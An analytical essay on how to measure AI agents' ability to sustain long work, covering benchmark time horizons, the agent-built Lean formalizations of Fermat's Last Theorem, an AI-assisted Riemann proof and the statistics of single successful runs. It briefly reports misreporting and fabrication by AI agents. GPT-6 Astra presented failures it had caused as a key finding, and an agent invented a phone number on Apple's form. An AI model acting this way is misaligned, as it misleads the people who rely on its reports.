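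In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, Hong reported on six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, but none of the six models met the employee standard.

Models may have averaged 65% by satisfying the easier items on the list, so the score doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. A person still has to read the whole output to find which parts are wrong. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every one of these tasks if an employee had submitted it.

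The October models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. They could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

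A colleague who noticed the blank answers might have saved that experiment by asking about the token limit. OpenAI's classifier could then have recorded a success with one intervention, while Epoch's test counted the fault against the model. Other faults would take more explaining to fix. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but designed a graphic so crowded that it was hard to read, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple chart. Someone would have to explain to the model which information to leave out and why.

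Epoch has already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models have learned to do keeps the test difficult, but the average score could then stay level even as agents take over more of the work.

Agents' output can be valuable to people who know how to use it, even when it falls below an employee's standard. In a survey of 101 people for OpenAI's November report, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Yet the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgment.

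### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

Naam uses internal records from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate how long a task agents can do at work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, benchmarks imply agents can do tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google observed. The Google data come from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, a document describing the model and its test results.

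For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam used estimates that convert a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR horizon, rather than horizons METR had measured for these models. Any error in the conversion therefore affects the ratios. The ratios also depend on the choice of model. They are 33 and 41 when the models on the two sides match, but 133 and 177 when Naam instead uses the estimate for the frontier on 1 September, 26.7 hours. Dividing 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

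For a rough check, we can fit the logistic curve from the first section to OpenAI's published success rates. We treat tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7, using the geometric mean of each range. In October, the odds of unaided success were 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.54 for the longer ones, so the slope b is ln(0.85/0.54), or about 0.46. The same calculation for March gives the first column below.

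| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Sixteen minutes is close enough to Naam's 12 to suggest that he read OpenAI's data fairly, but it is far below the shortest band in the calculation, so the true figure could be quite different. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, and the table supports this. The 50% horizon, however, grew 2.6 times in seven months, doubling about every five months. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown 3.8 times. Progress was therefore slower on OpenAI's own tasks than on METR's, but the gap is much smaller at 50% success than at 80%. The shifting choice of tasks affects both rows.

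METR's hours and OpenAI's may also measure different things. METR advises reading its hours as the time a new hire or freelancer with little or no prior context would need, and in the small test on its own code, such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the time of a researcher who already knows the code, the same task could count as ten hours in METR's suite and one hour at OpenAI. That difference alone could account for a large part of a 33-fold gap.

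Another difficulty is that some requests may be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. METR has watched people finish many of its tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent to make an unworkable idea work. If a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at most 80% of the time, and an imperfect one would have no 80% horizon. Under that assumption, counting only the possible tasks would raise the 80% horizon implied by OpenAI's October rates from 16 minutes to about 44.

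Errors in the human times are too small to explain the gap by themselves, since ErnestScribbler found that a large consistent error would change horizons by a factor of 2.3. Moss argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long even for METR's own tasks. If he is right, most of the gap comes from how the curve handles tasks of unequal difficulty, and the difference between benchmarks and work explains only the remaining factor of about three.

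Naam's ratio is a poor estimate of how wrong METR's measurements are, but it does show the risk of using them to decide how long to leave an agent alone. By METR's own account, its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while most real work draws on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. In its January note, METR adds that it mostly builds tasks that models can't yet do but might manage in a year or two, so its suite is less likely to include work that will stay out of reach for longer. METR also cites OpenAI's results on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark made from paid freelance jobs. The price of a job should roughly follow the hours it takes, yet it didn't correlate with a model's chance of success, and METR could not explain why.

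METR used longer, more open-ended tasks in its November update partly to narrow this gap, and Naam credits METR for the effort. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long studied AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, according to Newsroom America.

Naam's comparison leaves out Anthropic almost entirely, because the company has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's. One objection in his addendum is that Anthropic may be far ahead. METR examined internal evidence at Anthropic for an assessment in early November, but the company redacted much of what METR found most informative.

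## 2026: very long runs in mathematics and software

The tasks behind OpenAI's published success rates would take a person two to eight hours. In 2026, agents also finished a few jobs that would have taken groups of specialists years. The best documented are two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic published in September and November. A researcher gave the agents occasional directions on the September proof, but nobody directed them on the November one.

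### Fermat's Last Theorem as a job for agents

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n if n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book around 1637. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, and he published the first correct proof in 1995.

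Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 129 pages, including a companion paper with Richard Taylor, but it leaves out steps that specialists find obvious and relies on a large body of earlier work, most of which nobody had formalized. Kevin Buzzard's project at Imperial College London has five years of funding to formalize the theorem. Its current phase will assume some deep results from before 1990 and isn't meant to produce a complete proof.

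In outline, the proof assumes a solution exists and uses it to build an elliptic curve (a type of cubic equation) with strange properties. Wiles showed that such a curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem by Kenneth Ribet then narrows the possible modular forms to a class with no members, so the solution can't exist. Each part depends on other large theorems, including one by Barry Mazur and one by Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell.

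TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half" of mathematics, discovery being the harder. Still, verification tests a model's ability to sustain work more directly than a short original proof does.

### Prove2Me's graph of statements

Anthropic reports that its early attempts started well but failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), a page from a Columbia University lab, adds that the agents duplicated work. These attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, or roughly 700,000 lines, not counting automatically generated code.

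The project succeeded after Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher in charge, moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that his group at Columbia had developed with colleagues elsewhere. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why large teams of agents do badly with the more obvious method of filling gaps in a shared set of files. Agents that edit the same file interfere with each other. A change to one lemma (a smaller theorem used to prove a larger one) also forces Lean to recheck everything that depends on it, and someone has to merge all the edits.

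Prove2Me stores each statement separately from its proof. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a theorem about n-dimensional cubes. If you choose more than half of a cube's corners, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. The proof uses four lemmas. One gives the eigenvalues of a certain matrix, and another limits how far they can fall when you delete rows and columns. A third relates the largest eigenvalue to the number of neighbours, and a small fourth lemma connects the matrix to the cube.

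An agent can write the proof of the main theorem before anyone has proved the lemmas. It imports the four statements as assumptions, and Lean checks that the theorem follows from them. The platform calls this a proof-sketch. Each lemma then becomes an open problem that another agent can solve, or split again, without loading the main theorem. The platform applies one rule throughout the graph:

S is proved if Lean accepts a proof of S from its children, and every child of S is proved.

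A statement's children are the statements its proof imports. A statement with no children needs a complete proof of its own. When an agent proves the last open lemma, the platform automatically marks the statements above it as proved.

The graph therefore serves as the project's memory. An agent that no longer has the earlier work in its context can query the platform for statements that are still open and ready to work on. It can also search plain-language descriptions to check whether a result it needs has already been proved. Nobody can edit a statement after publication, so an agent can't break another's proof by rewording a statement the proof relies on.

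An agent can also prove that a statement is false. During work on the cube theorem, an agent built a proof-sketch on a lemma that another agent then disproved. The first agent published a corrected version with the missing condition, and that version completed the branch.

The graph also lets agents do much more of the work in parallel. Suppose a proof has a chain of 20 lemmas, each of which depends on the one before and takes an agent 10 hours. Proving them in order would take 200 hours. If the agents can write down all 20 statements in the first 10 hours, 20 agents can then prove them at the same time, for a total of 20 hours. This cuts the working chain, the D of the first section, to a tenth of its length, even though each lemma still logically depends on the one before.

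This only works if someone can state the result of a step before completing it. A person debugging a program usually can't, because the next fault appears only after they have fixed the last one. The statements also have to be right, because if lemma 12 turns out to be false, the agent proving lemma 13 may have to start again.

### Eleven days in August

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of the run, which began early on 7 August. Dozens of agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. They wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's statements and proved them. People wrote the one-line statement of the theorem and no other mathematics.

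The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They finished the part based on Mazur's work on day 5 and the central step of Ribet's argument on day 8. They completed the Langlands–Tunnell part at 11:05 a.m. on day 11 and proved the last open statement at about 10 that evening. Within seconds, the platform marked the whole theorem as proved. By then they had proved about 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,511.

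The agents were poor at estimating how long their own work would take. On the morning of day 5, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. On day 10, an agent finished a step in 2 hours 16 minutes for which the plan had allowed weeks, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. Another agent's estimate of a few days for a lemma was much too short, because, as a second agent noticed, the lemma required Ribet's theorem, for which the plan had allowed months.

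Peng gave the agents brief directions, including "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and a request to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The request gave them no mathematical help, since the proof needed every branch eventually, though it may have saved time. The remark about the Jacobian was a little more substantial because it identified an object that much of the later work would need. Anthropic also mentions encouragement from people and a human reviewer's remark about which of Mazur's arguments the agents had followed, made after they had proved that part.

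The most important human contribution probably came before the run, when the researchers saw why the earlier teams had failed and replaced the scaffold. The agents also adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and another public project, and built on Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

The most common serious mistake in Anthropic's account was stating a false lemma. Agents can waste days trying to prove one, so other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it. A false lemma can't lead Lean to accept a false theorem, because the lemma can't be proved and any proof that relies on it stays incomplete.

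These checks sometimes failed too. On the last morning, an agent approved a lemma by arguing that it held in a particular case. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample. That evening, about an hour and a half before the run ended, an agent found that it had approved another lemma by cancelling a multiplication that can't be cancelled, much like concluding from x² = y² that x = y. It had rechecked the lemma only because another agent objected. The agents repaired a large fraction of their errors (r in the formula from the section on reliability), partly because different agents examined the same statement.

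### Checking and maintaining 13 million lines

A "proved" mark on Prove2Me didn't fully verify a theorem, because the platform tests each proof only against the statements of its children. If A's proof assumed B and B's proof assumed A, each could pass on its own. When a team member asked that night whether the theorem was formalized, an agent replied that it was proved on the platform but hadn't yet been independently checked.

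The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform the next morning. A day later, it built them as a single project, set up to fail if any proof had a gap or relied on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. A comparison tool confirmed that the agents had proved the intended statement, and nanoda, a separately written version of Lean's core checker, accepted the whole proof.

The second checker matters because Lean itself can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean mark a bogus short proof of the same theorem as checked. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Exploiting it took deliberately strange code, and a proof that also passes a separately written checker is very unlikely to depend on such a bug by accident.

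Buzzard called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and confirmed that it assumes only the axioms of mathematics. But the proof would be hard for people to read or maintain. About two weeks after the run, the team asked Claude to compare the proof with the Imperial project. Claude noted that roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and that over 300 files redeclare the same basic lemma. One upgrade of Lean required changes to 26% of the proof files.

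Some of this waste comes from the method. Because each proof compiles separately, many agents can work at once, but each may rebuild the same small tools. The proof's 13 million lines, more than five times as many as in Mathlib, are therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the agents did.

### A thousand agents without Prove2Me

Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes a test of whether a newer model could produce the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher's directions. A team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 succeeded in 28.7 hours. The team used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier effort, and its proof was about 1.9 million lines, a seventh as long. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 gives a list price of $40 per million output tokens, at which that output would cost about $80,000, excluding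 input.

One agent was prompted to lead by dividing the problem and assigning the parts. The other 999 were prompted to act as helpers and expect work from the lead. Each agent had a command line, a file editor, Lean and its own copy of the files, all on a separate virtual machine without internet access. The agents merged finished work into a shared repository, where a program graded it. They used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished.

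All of these are general-purpose tools. The database served some of the same functions as Prove2Me's graph, but the agents had to decide what to record in it. When ordinary software replaces a scaffold built for one kind of job, as it also replaced SWE-agent's special editor, the model has taken over some of the scaffold's organizing.

However, the agents had a lot of help at the start. Martin lists 60 statements to prove, the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it, each with a one-line description. The agents also received the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas with proofs from the September project. A single lemma near the top of the graph can rest on thousands of others, so 47 lemmas can be substantial help even though the number is small next to 29,511.

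The milestones gave the agents part of a plan, and the definitions left them with fewer decisions than the August team had to make. A poor definition can make later theorems impossible to prove or lead to proofs of the wrong result. The August agents also spent time on false statements, whereas these agents started with milestones that people had reason to trust.

Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, describes the team as one manager and 999 assistants with no human directing them, which is accurate for the 28.7 hours of the run. However, the scaffold sent the manager 19 automatic reminders, on average one every hour and a half, that stated the remaining time and encouraged it to keep going. The reminders contained no mathematics, but the manager might have stopped early without them, as other Fable models sometimes did.

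In an earlier set-up with fewer agents, about 100 agents shared one machine, and more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Using separate virtual machines solved this. The failures are weak evidence about the model, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to solve the same engineering problem.

The 28.7-hour run was about nine times as fast as the 11-day one. Run time equals the number of tokens written divided by the number written per hour:

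T = N / R

N fell to a third of its earlier value, and R tripled from about 23 million tokens an hour for the August team to about 70 million. Together, these changes give the factor of nine.

The larger team can explain the increase in R. But if "dozens" of agents means about 50, the team was 20 times larger and wrote only three times as fast. Many helpers probably spent much of the run waiting for assignments, other agents' results or Lean's checks. The fall in N could come from a better model, the material supplied at the start, or less duplicated work. A run of Fable 5.2 that began with only the final statement would help separate these explanations.

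The number of agents is a poor guide to output in other projects too. Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me formalized a textbook on decision-making under uncertainty in 13 days, writing 151,000 lines. A centralized system with an older model used 30,000 agents to write 130,000 lines formalizing a different textbook in seven days. The books and models differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the reduction in agents came from the platform.

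### The Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 required new ideas as well as formalization. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer in a fairly regular way. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below a million, and the true count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate for the primes up to x does not grow much faster than √x.

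*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which the mathematician Levent Alpöge describes working on the proof with Claude. Alpöge had the idea of combining two quite different methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him as they approached the end. In the example Alpöge chose to show other mathematicians, the proof needed a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed that the chain should have length √X for a sum of length X.

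Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a related result that OpenAI had announced, and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. The six weeks include Alpöge's own thinking, many exchanges with Claude and outside help, so they do not represent a six-week run.

Alpöge and Claude also formalized the argument, and the Lean and Mathlib communities verified it. Of these cases, the Riemann proof is the strongest evidence that a model can contribute original ideas to a very hard problem. It is weaker evidence that a model can work alone, because a leading expert chose the direction, and most mathematicians couldn't have given the same guidance. The letter doesn't show whether Claude could have found the right setting without him.

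### Continuous runs, joined runs and parallel work

Of the three proofs, only the 1,000-agent team's came from a continuous run without human intervention, though people had prepared much of its starting material. The Riemann proof combined many pieces of work by a person and a model. In software, the 19-day MirrorCode run also had no human intervention. The August project was a continuous run too, but a researcher intervened at times, and it reused code from failed runs.

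The Fermat runs were largely parallel. The 1,000-agent run took 28.7 hours of agent time, so no chain of dependent steps in it can have taken longer than that. Multiplying by the number of agents gives 28,700 agent-hours, but that total reflects the size of the team and includes any time agents spent waiting. The lead agent provides the best evidence of sustained work by a single agent, because it had to keep dividing and assigning the remaining work until the team finished.

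The search for the Riemann proof was probably much less parallel. Alpöge and Claude couldn't divide the problem among a thousand agents until they knew which statements would lead to the proof. The formalization that followed could be split up much like Fermat's.

| Case | Time | Agents | What people supplied | What checked the result | One run or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September | 11 days | Dozens | The theorem's statement, Prove2Me, occasional priorities and encouragement; code from failed attempts and public projects | Lean, a comparison tool and a second checker | One run with interventions |
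| Fermat's Last Theorem, November | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | 60 statements, definitions, a one-sentence route, 47 proved lemmas, roles and a program that sent 19 reminders | Lean and an automatic grader | One run without human interventions |
| Riemann hypothesis | About six weeks | Claude; number of agents not given | The initial combination of ideas, the right setting and continuing guidance | Lean and its user community | Many pieces of work joined by a person |

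## What one successful run can show about a trend

In one run, 1,000 agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. This shows that the system can do the job at least once, in the conditions of that run. It doesn't show that the system would succeed on most attempts or that newer models do such work better than older ones, although people often infer both from a result like this. To measure the system's reliability, someone has to repeat the run and count the successes. Finding out whether newer models do better also requires the same count for an older model in the same conditions.

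### How much a few runs reveal

Suppose a system succeeds at a job with a fixed probability p, and its attempts are independent. The chance of n successes in n attempts is p^n. A standard 95% confidence interval excludes any p so low that this chance would be under 2.5%, which puts the lower end of the interval at:

lower bound = 0.025^(1/n)

| Result | Lower bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
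| 1 success in 1 attempt | 2.5% |
| 3 in 3 | 29% |
| 5 in 5 | 48% |
| 10 in 10 | 69% |
| 20 in 20 | 83% |
| 72 in 72 | 95% |

A single success is therefore compatible with a system that fails 39 times out of 40. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on AISI's network, which puts the lower bound on its success rate there at 74%. (The 78% given earlier is a one-sided bound, which allows a 5% chance of error at the low end instead of 2.5%.) Even 72 successes would establish the rate only for that network and set-up.

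Comparing two models takes more than one run of each. Suppose a new model and an old one each make one attempt, and only the new one succeeds. If the two were equally good, the old model would have been just as likely to get the one success, so the result is very weak evidence of a difference. Now suppose each model makes three attempts, and three of the six succeed. If the models were equally good, there would be a 5% chance that all three successes came from the new one.

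Smaller differences are harder to detect. The later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version in 3 of 10. If the nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the later version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. An evaluator would need roughly 42 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

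A single success is more informative if older models have already failed many times. Suppose an old model has failed 30 times and a new one succeeds on its first try. If the models were equally good and only one of the 31 attempts succeeded, the chance that it was the new model's would be 1 in 31, or about 3%. Most of this evidence comes from the 30 failures, so the comparison is possible only if someone recorded them.

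### Unreported attempts

A system that succeeds with probability p produces at least one success in m attempts with probability:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

A system with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. If the developer publishes only the success, readers can't distinguish this system from one that always works. The same thing can happen without anyone hiding failures, because twenty teams might each try once and only the team that succeeds would have something to announce.

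Research papers written by AI raise the same problem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can generate papers cheaply, submit many of them for blind review and report only the acceptances. Whether a paper is accepted also depends partly on which reviewers it happens to get. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice assigned the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

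Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 is a better documented case because the number of attempts is known. Three of its papers entered review at a 2025 workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. One success in three is compatible with any success rate from about 1% to 91%. That range is wide, but it is more informative than the acceptance alone.

Anthropic disclosed that its early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem had failed, and Martin reported trouble with the 100-agent runs. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of attempts with each set-up and a rule for whether a run that crashed because it ran out of memory counts as a failure.

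### Comparing the two Fermat runs

The first Fermat run was already fairly independent. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes Claude as working "largely autonomously" for the 11 days. The second run was about nine times as fast, but its newer model was only one of several changes that could have affected its speed. Anthropic also enlarged the team from dozens of agents to 1,000, replaced Prove2Me with general-purpose tools and a database, appointed a lead agent, removed the researcher's directions, and supplied 60 statements, their definitions, a sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas.

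Statisticians call this confounding, meaning several possible causes changed together and their effects can't be told apart. Some of the changes made the job easier and others probably made it harder, so the model's own contribution could be much smaller than the overall gain, or even larger.

Two comparison runs would isolate the effect of changing the model. The first would put the August model in the November set-up, with the same 1,000 agents, tools, reminders and starting material. The second would run the early version of Fable 5.2 on Prove2Me with the August team size and material, and the researcher would give the same directions at the same stages of the proof.

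If the older model took 60 hours in the November set-up, the change of set-up would account for a factor of 4.4 (264 hours to 60) and the change of model for a factor of 2.1 (60 hours to 28.7). If the second comparison gave a very different factor for the model, the newer model's advantage would depend on the set-up, as on WeaveBench, where each model did best in its own developer's scaffold.

Both comparisons would need several repetitions, and each run like the one in November would cost roughly $80,000 in output tokens. A single branch of the proof, such as Mazur's theorem, would be a cheaper test.

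### Targets named in advance

A single result is most informative when people chose the target long before anyone could reach it. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who says that for three decades the Riemann hypothesis had been the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign, so they could not have picked it after seeing which problems AI could solve. Until November, Yudkowsky says, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only those famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

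The Fermat formalization shares some of this advantage, because the computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed it about a decade after Wiles published his proof, long before language models could attempt it.

The Riemann hypothesis was so well known that people had also forecast when it would be resolved. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't keep their forecasts up to date, so real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still much later than 2026.

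A surprise like this can be good evidence about the speed of progress. Suppose someone had been weighing two accounts, a slow one under which a proof by the end of 2026 had a 1% chance and a fast one under which it had a 20% chance. The proof would multiply the odds of the fast account over the slow one by 20. That factor is the ratio of the two predictions, so anyone who chose the predictions after seeing the proof could get any factor they liked. Both predictions would also have to be about Claude working with a leading mathematician, not alone.

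People can easily infer too much from one success. A prediction market had put the chance of someone settling P versus NP, another famous problem, before 2028 at 5%. Within a week of the proof, that estimate rose to more than 50%. Mowshowitz thought 5% was too low but called the new estimate an overreaction.

Naming targets in advance also gives less protection against selection after the fact when there are many targets. If each of ten famous problems has a 10% chance of being solved in a given year, the chance that at least one is solved is 65%. Citing only the solved one is still selecting after the fact. Writing down the whole list and counting the problems that remain unsolved avoids this.

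### From solved problems to a rate

Binder (2026) made such a count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. With help from Claude Fable, Binder ranked open problems by how often they appeared in the titles and abstracts of papers indexed in zbMATH Open, a database of mathematical literature. The ranking goes back to 1975, which provides a baseline for the recent rate of solutions.

| Rank | Solved, 1975–2025 | Share solved per year | Solved since May 2026 | Share solved, as a yearly rate |
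|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 1.0% | 5 | 95% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 1.0% | 4 | 38% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 1.1% | 23 | 62% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 1.3% | 63 | 60% |

At the old rate, the expected number of top 100 problems solved in six months was about 0.5. The actual number was 32, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Chance can't explain a difference this large, and Binder notes that it would still be remarkable even if several of the proofs were wrong.

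Binder also checked whether the solved problems were unusually well suited to AI. Explicit counterexamples resolved about one in five of the top-300 problems that AI solved, compared with one in four of the problems people solved over the previous decade. These figures don't support the suspicion some mathematicians had earlier in 2026 that models were mainly good at finding counterexamples.

Counting solutions against a fixed list controls for which problems are chosen, but not for how many attempts are made. Binder's rate is per problem per year, so it rises if models get better or if people try much more often. Binder suggests that extra effort on the most famous problems may be one reason that half of the top ten were solved. The count also shows only a jump between the past and one recent period. Showing a trend across model generations would require a separate count for each generation,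 with similar effort behind each.

The cost estimates make the unreported failures look more important. Binder estimates that the computation behind a solution cost $110 on average for the nine problems with usable data, excluding extreme cases and counting only the attempts that worked. If one attempt in a hundred works, each solution costs $11,000 once the failures are included, which a laboratory could easily afford. Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain because the laboratories publish so little of the necessary information.

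If $110 is roughly right, most of these solutions did not come from very long runs. Turning a solution into a computer-checked proof cost more, an average of $940 over 49 problems. Finding a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, cost an estimated $2.7 million. Binder's figures are therefore strong evidence that AI became much better at solving open problems in 2026, but weaker evidence that it became better at sustained work.

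### Whether capability has equal steps

Solved problems can be counted, but it is harder to say how much more capable one model is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can show this, because none has steps of equal size.

The step from 10 to 20 degrees on a thermometer is the same amount of warming as the step from 20 to 30, but equal differences in test scores don't necessarily reflect equal differences in ability. If one person gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better. We can infer the order of ability from the scores as long as the two are correlated, but we can infer the size of the gap only if score and ability are almost the same thing.

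Lewis applies this to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes that benchmark scores follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. That curve determines how much capability each extra point of score represents. Other curves fit the data about as well but would space the models differently.

Equal increases in a time horizon, measured in minutes, may not be equal increases in capability. In METR's corrected figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability is proportional to the horizon, the 426-minute increase between these two releases was a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis finds implausible. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points of tasks solved, so the same increase is also a gain of around eight points.

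Lewis suspects that the exponential trend comes partly from METR's use of human completion times. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Someone who knows the multiplication tables can answer a multiplication question in a second but might need weeks with a textbook to answer one question from a doctoral exam. A steady gain in a model's ability would then appear as exponential growth in the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human minutes.

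The same argument casts doubt on the acceleration in 2024, which began roughly when models had mastered METR's single-step tasks and were making most of their further gains on longer ones. If the longer tasks separate weak models from strong ones more sharply, steady progress would look faster from that point on. Nguyen and Fithian still found the acceleration when they used a more flexible curve, but their formula gives a model's ability the same weight on every task, so their result doesn't test this explanation.

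I think Lewis is right that "twice as capable" has no clear meaning, but this weakens claims about long runs less than claims about capability in general. Horizons still doubled every few months on the tasks METR used. Success rates, hours and costs on a fixed task also have their own units, so we can compare models on them without a scale of capability. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into AISI's network in less than half the time GPT-6 Astra took.

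### Designs that can show a trend

The cleanest test of a trend gives several generations of models the same task, scaffold, starting material and budget, and repeats every run. AISI's networks come close to this. METR also reuses one task across releases, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on it, and later in September METR (2026) included it among five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, based mainly on the speedrun and information from Anthropic.

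Testing both models on the same task removes one source of confounding, but one of them may be unusually good at that task. Using a set of different tasks reduces this risk, and each task then needs fewer repeat runs. Suppose an old and a new model each try 20 tasks once. Only the new model succeeds on eight tasks, only the old model succeeds on one, and they get the same result on the other 11. If the two were equally good, a split of at least eight to one in the new model's favour would occur only 2% of the time.

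Very large jobs are usually too expensive to repeat. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000. Running two models 42 times each at that price would cost nearly $1.7 million.

Kapoor and colleagues nevertheless defend single evaluations of this kind. Any task specified precisely enough to be scored automatically can also be used for training, so benchmarks can make models look better than they are. Benchmarks can also make models look worse than they are, for example when a website's human-verification check stops an agent. In a single long evaluation, a person can clear such an obstacle so that the run continues, and read the full record afterwards.

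For their own example, they had an agent publish an app in Apple's App Store. Claude Opus 4.6 built a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost around $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on checking whether Apple had replied.

People intervened five times. Apple's rules or a software crash made four of these necessary, and the fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form. This was in the log but would not have appeared in a simple record of success.

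Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluations can't cleanly rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. The evaluations are most useful where even one success matters. Once one agent can build and publish an app for $25, Apple has reason to prepare for many more of them, even if many attempts fail. For questions of reliability, Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting success rates at a given cost where possible, along with every intervention and the reason for it.

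Kirgis and colleagues, an overlapping group, followed this advice and published failures. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex scaffold failed in much the same ways.

Before the runs, the group asked 12 collaborators for predictions to guard against hindsight bias. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would be good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Most also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but the agents handled nearly all the engineering alone.

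Two failures in two attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 84%, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The records of the runs are more informative. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both agents used less than half of their budget for model calls, so more time probably would not have helped them succeed.

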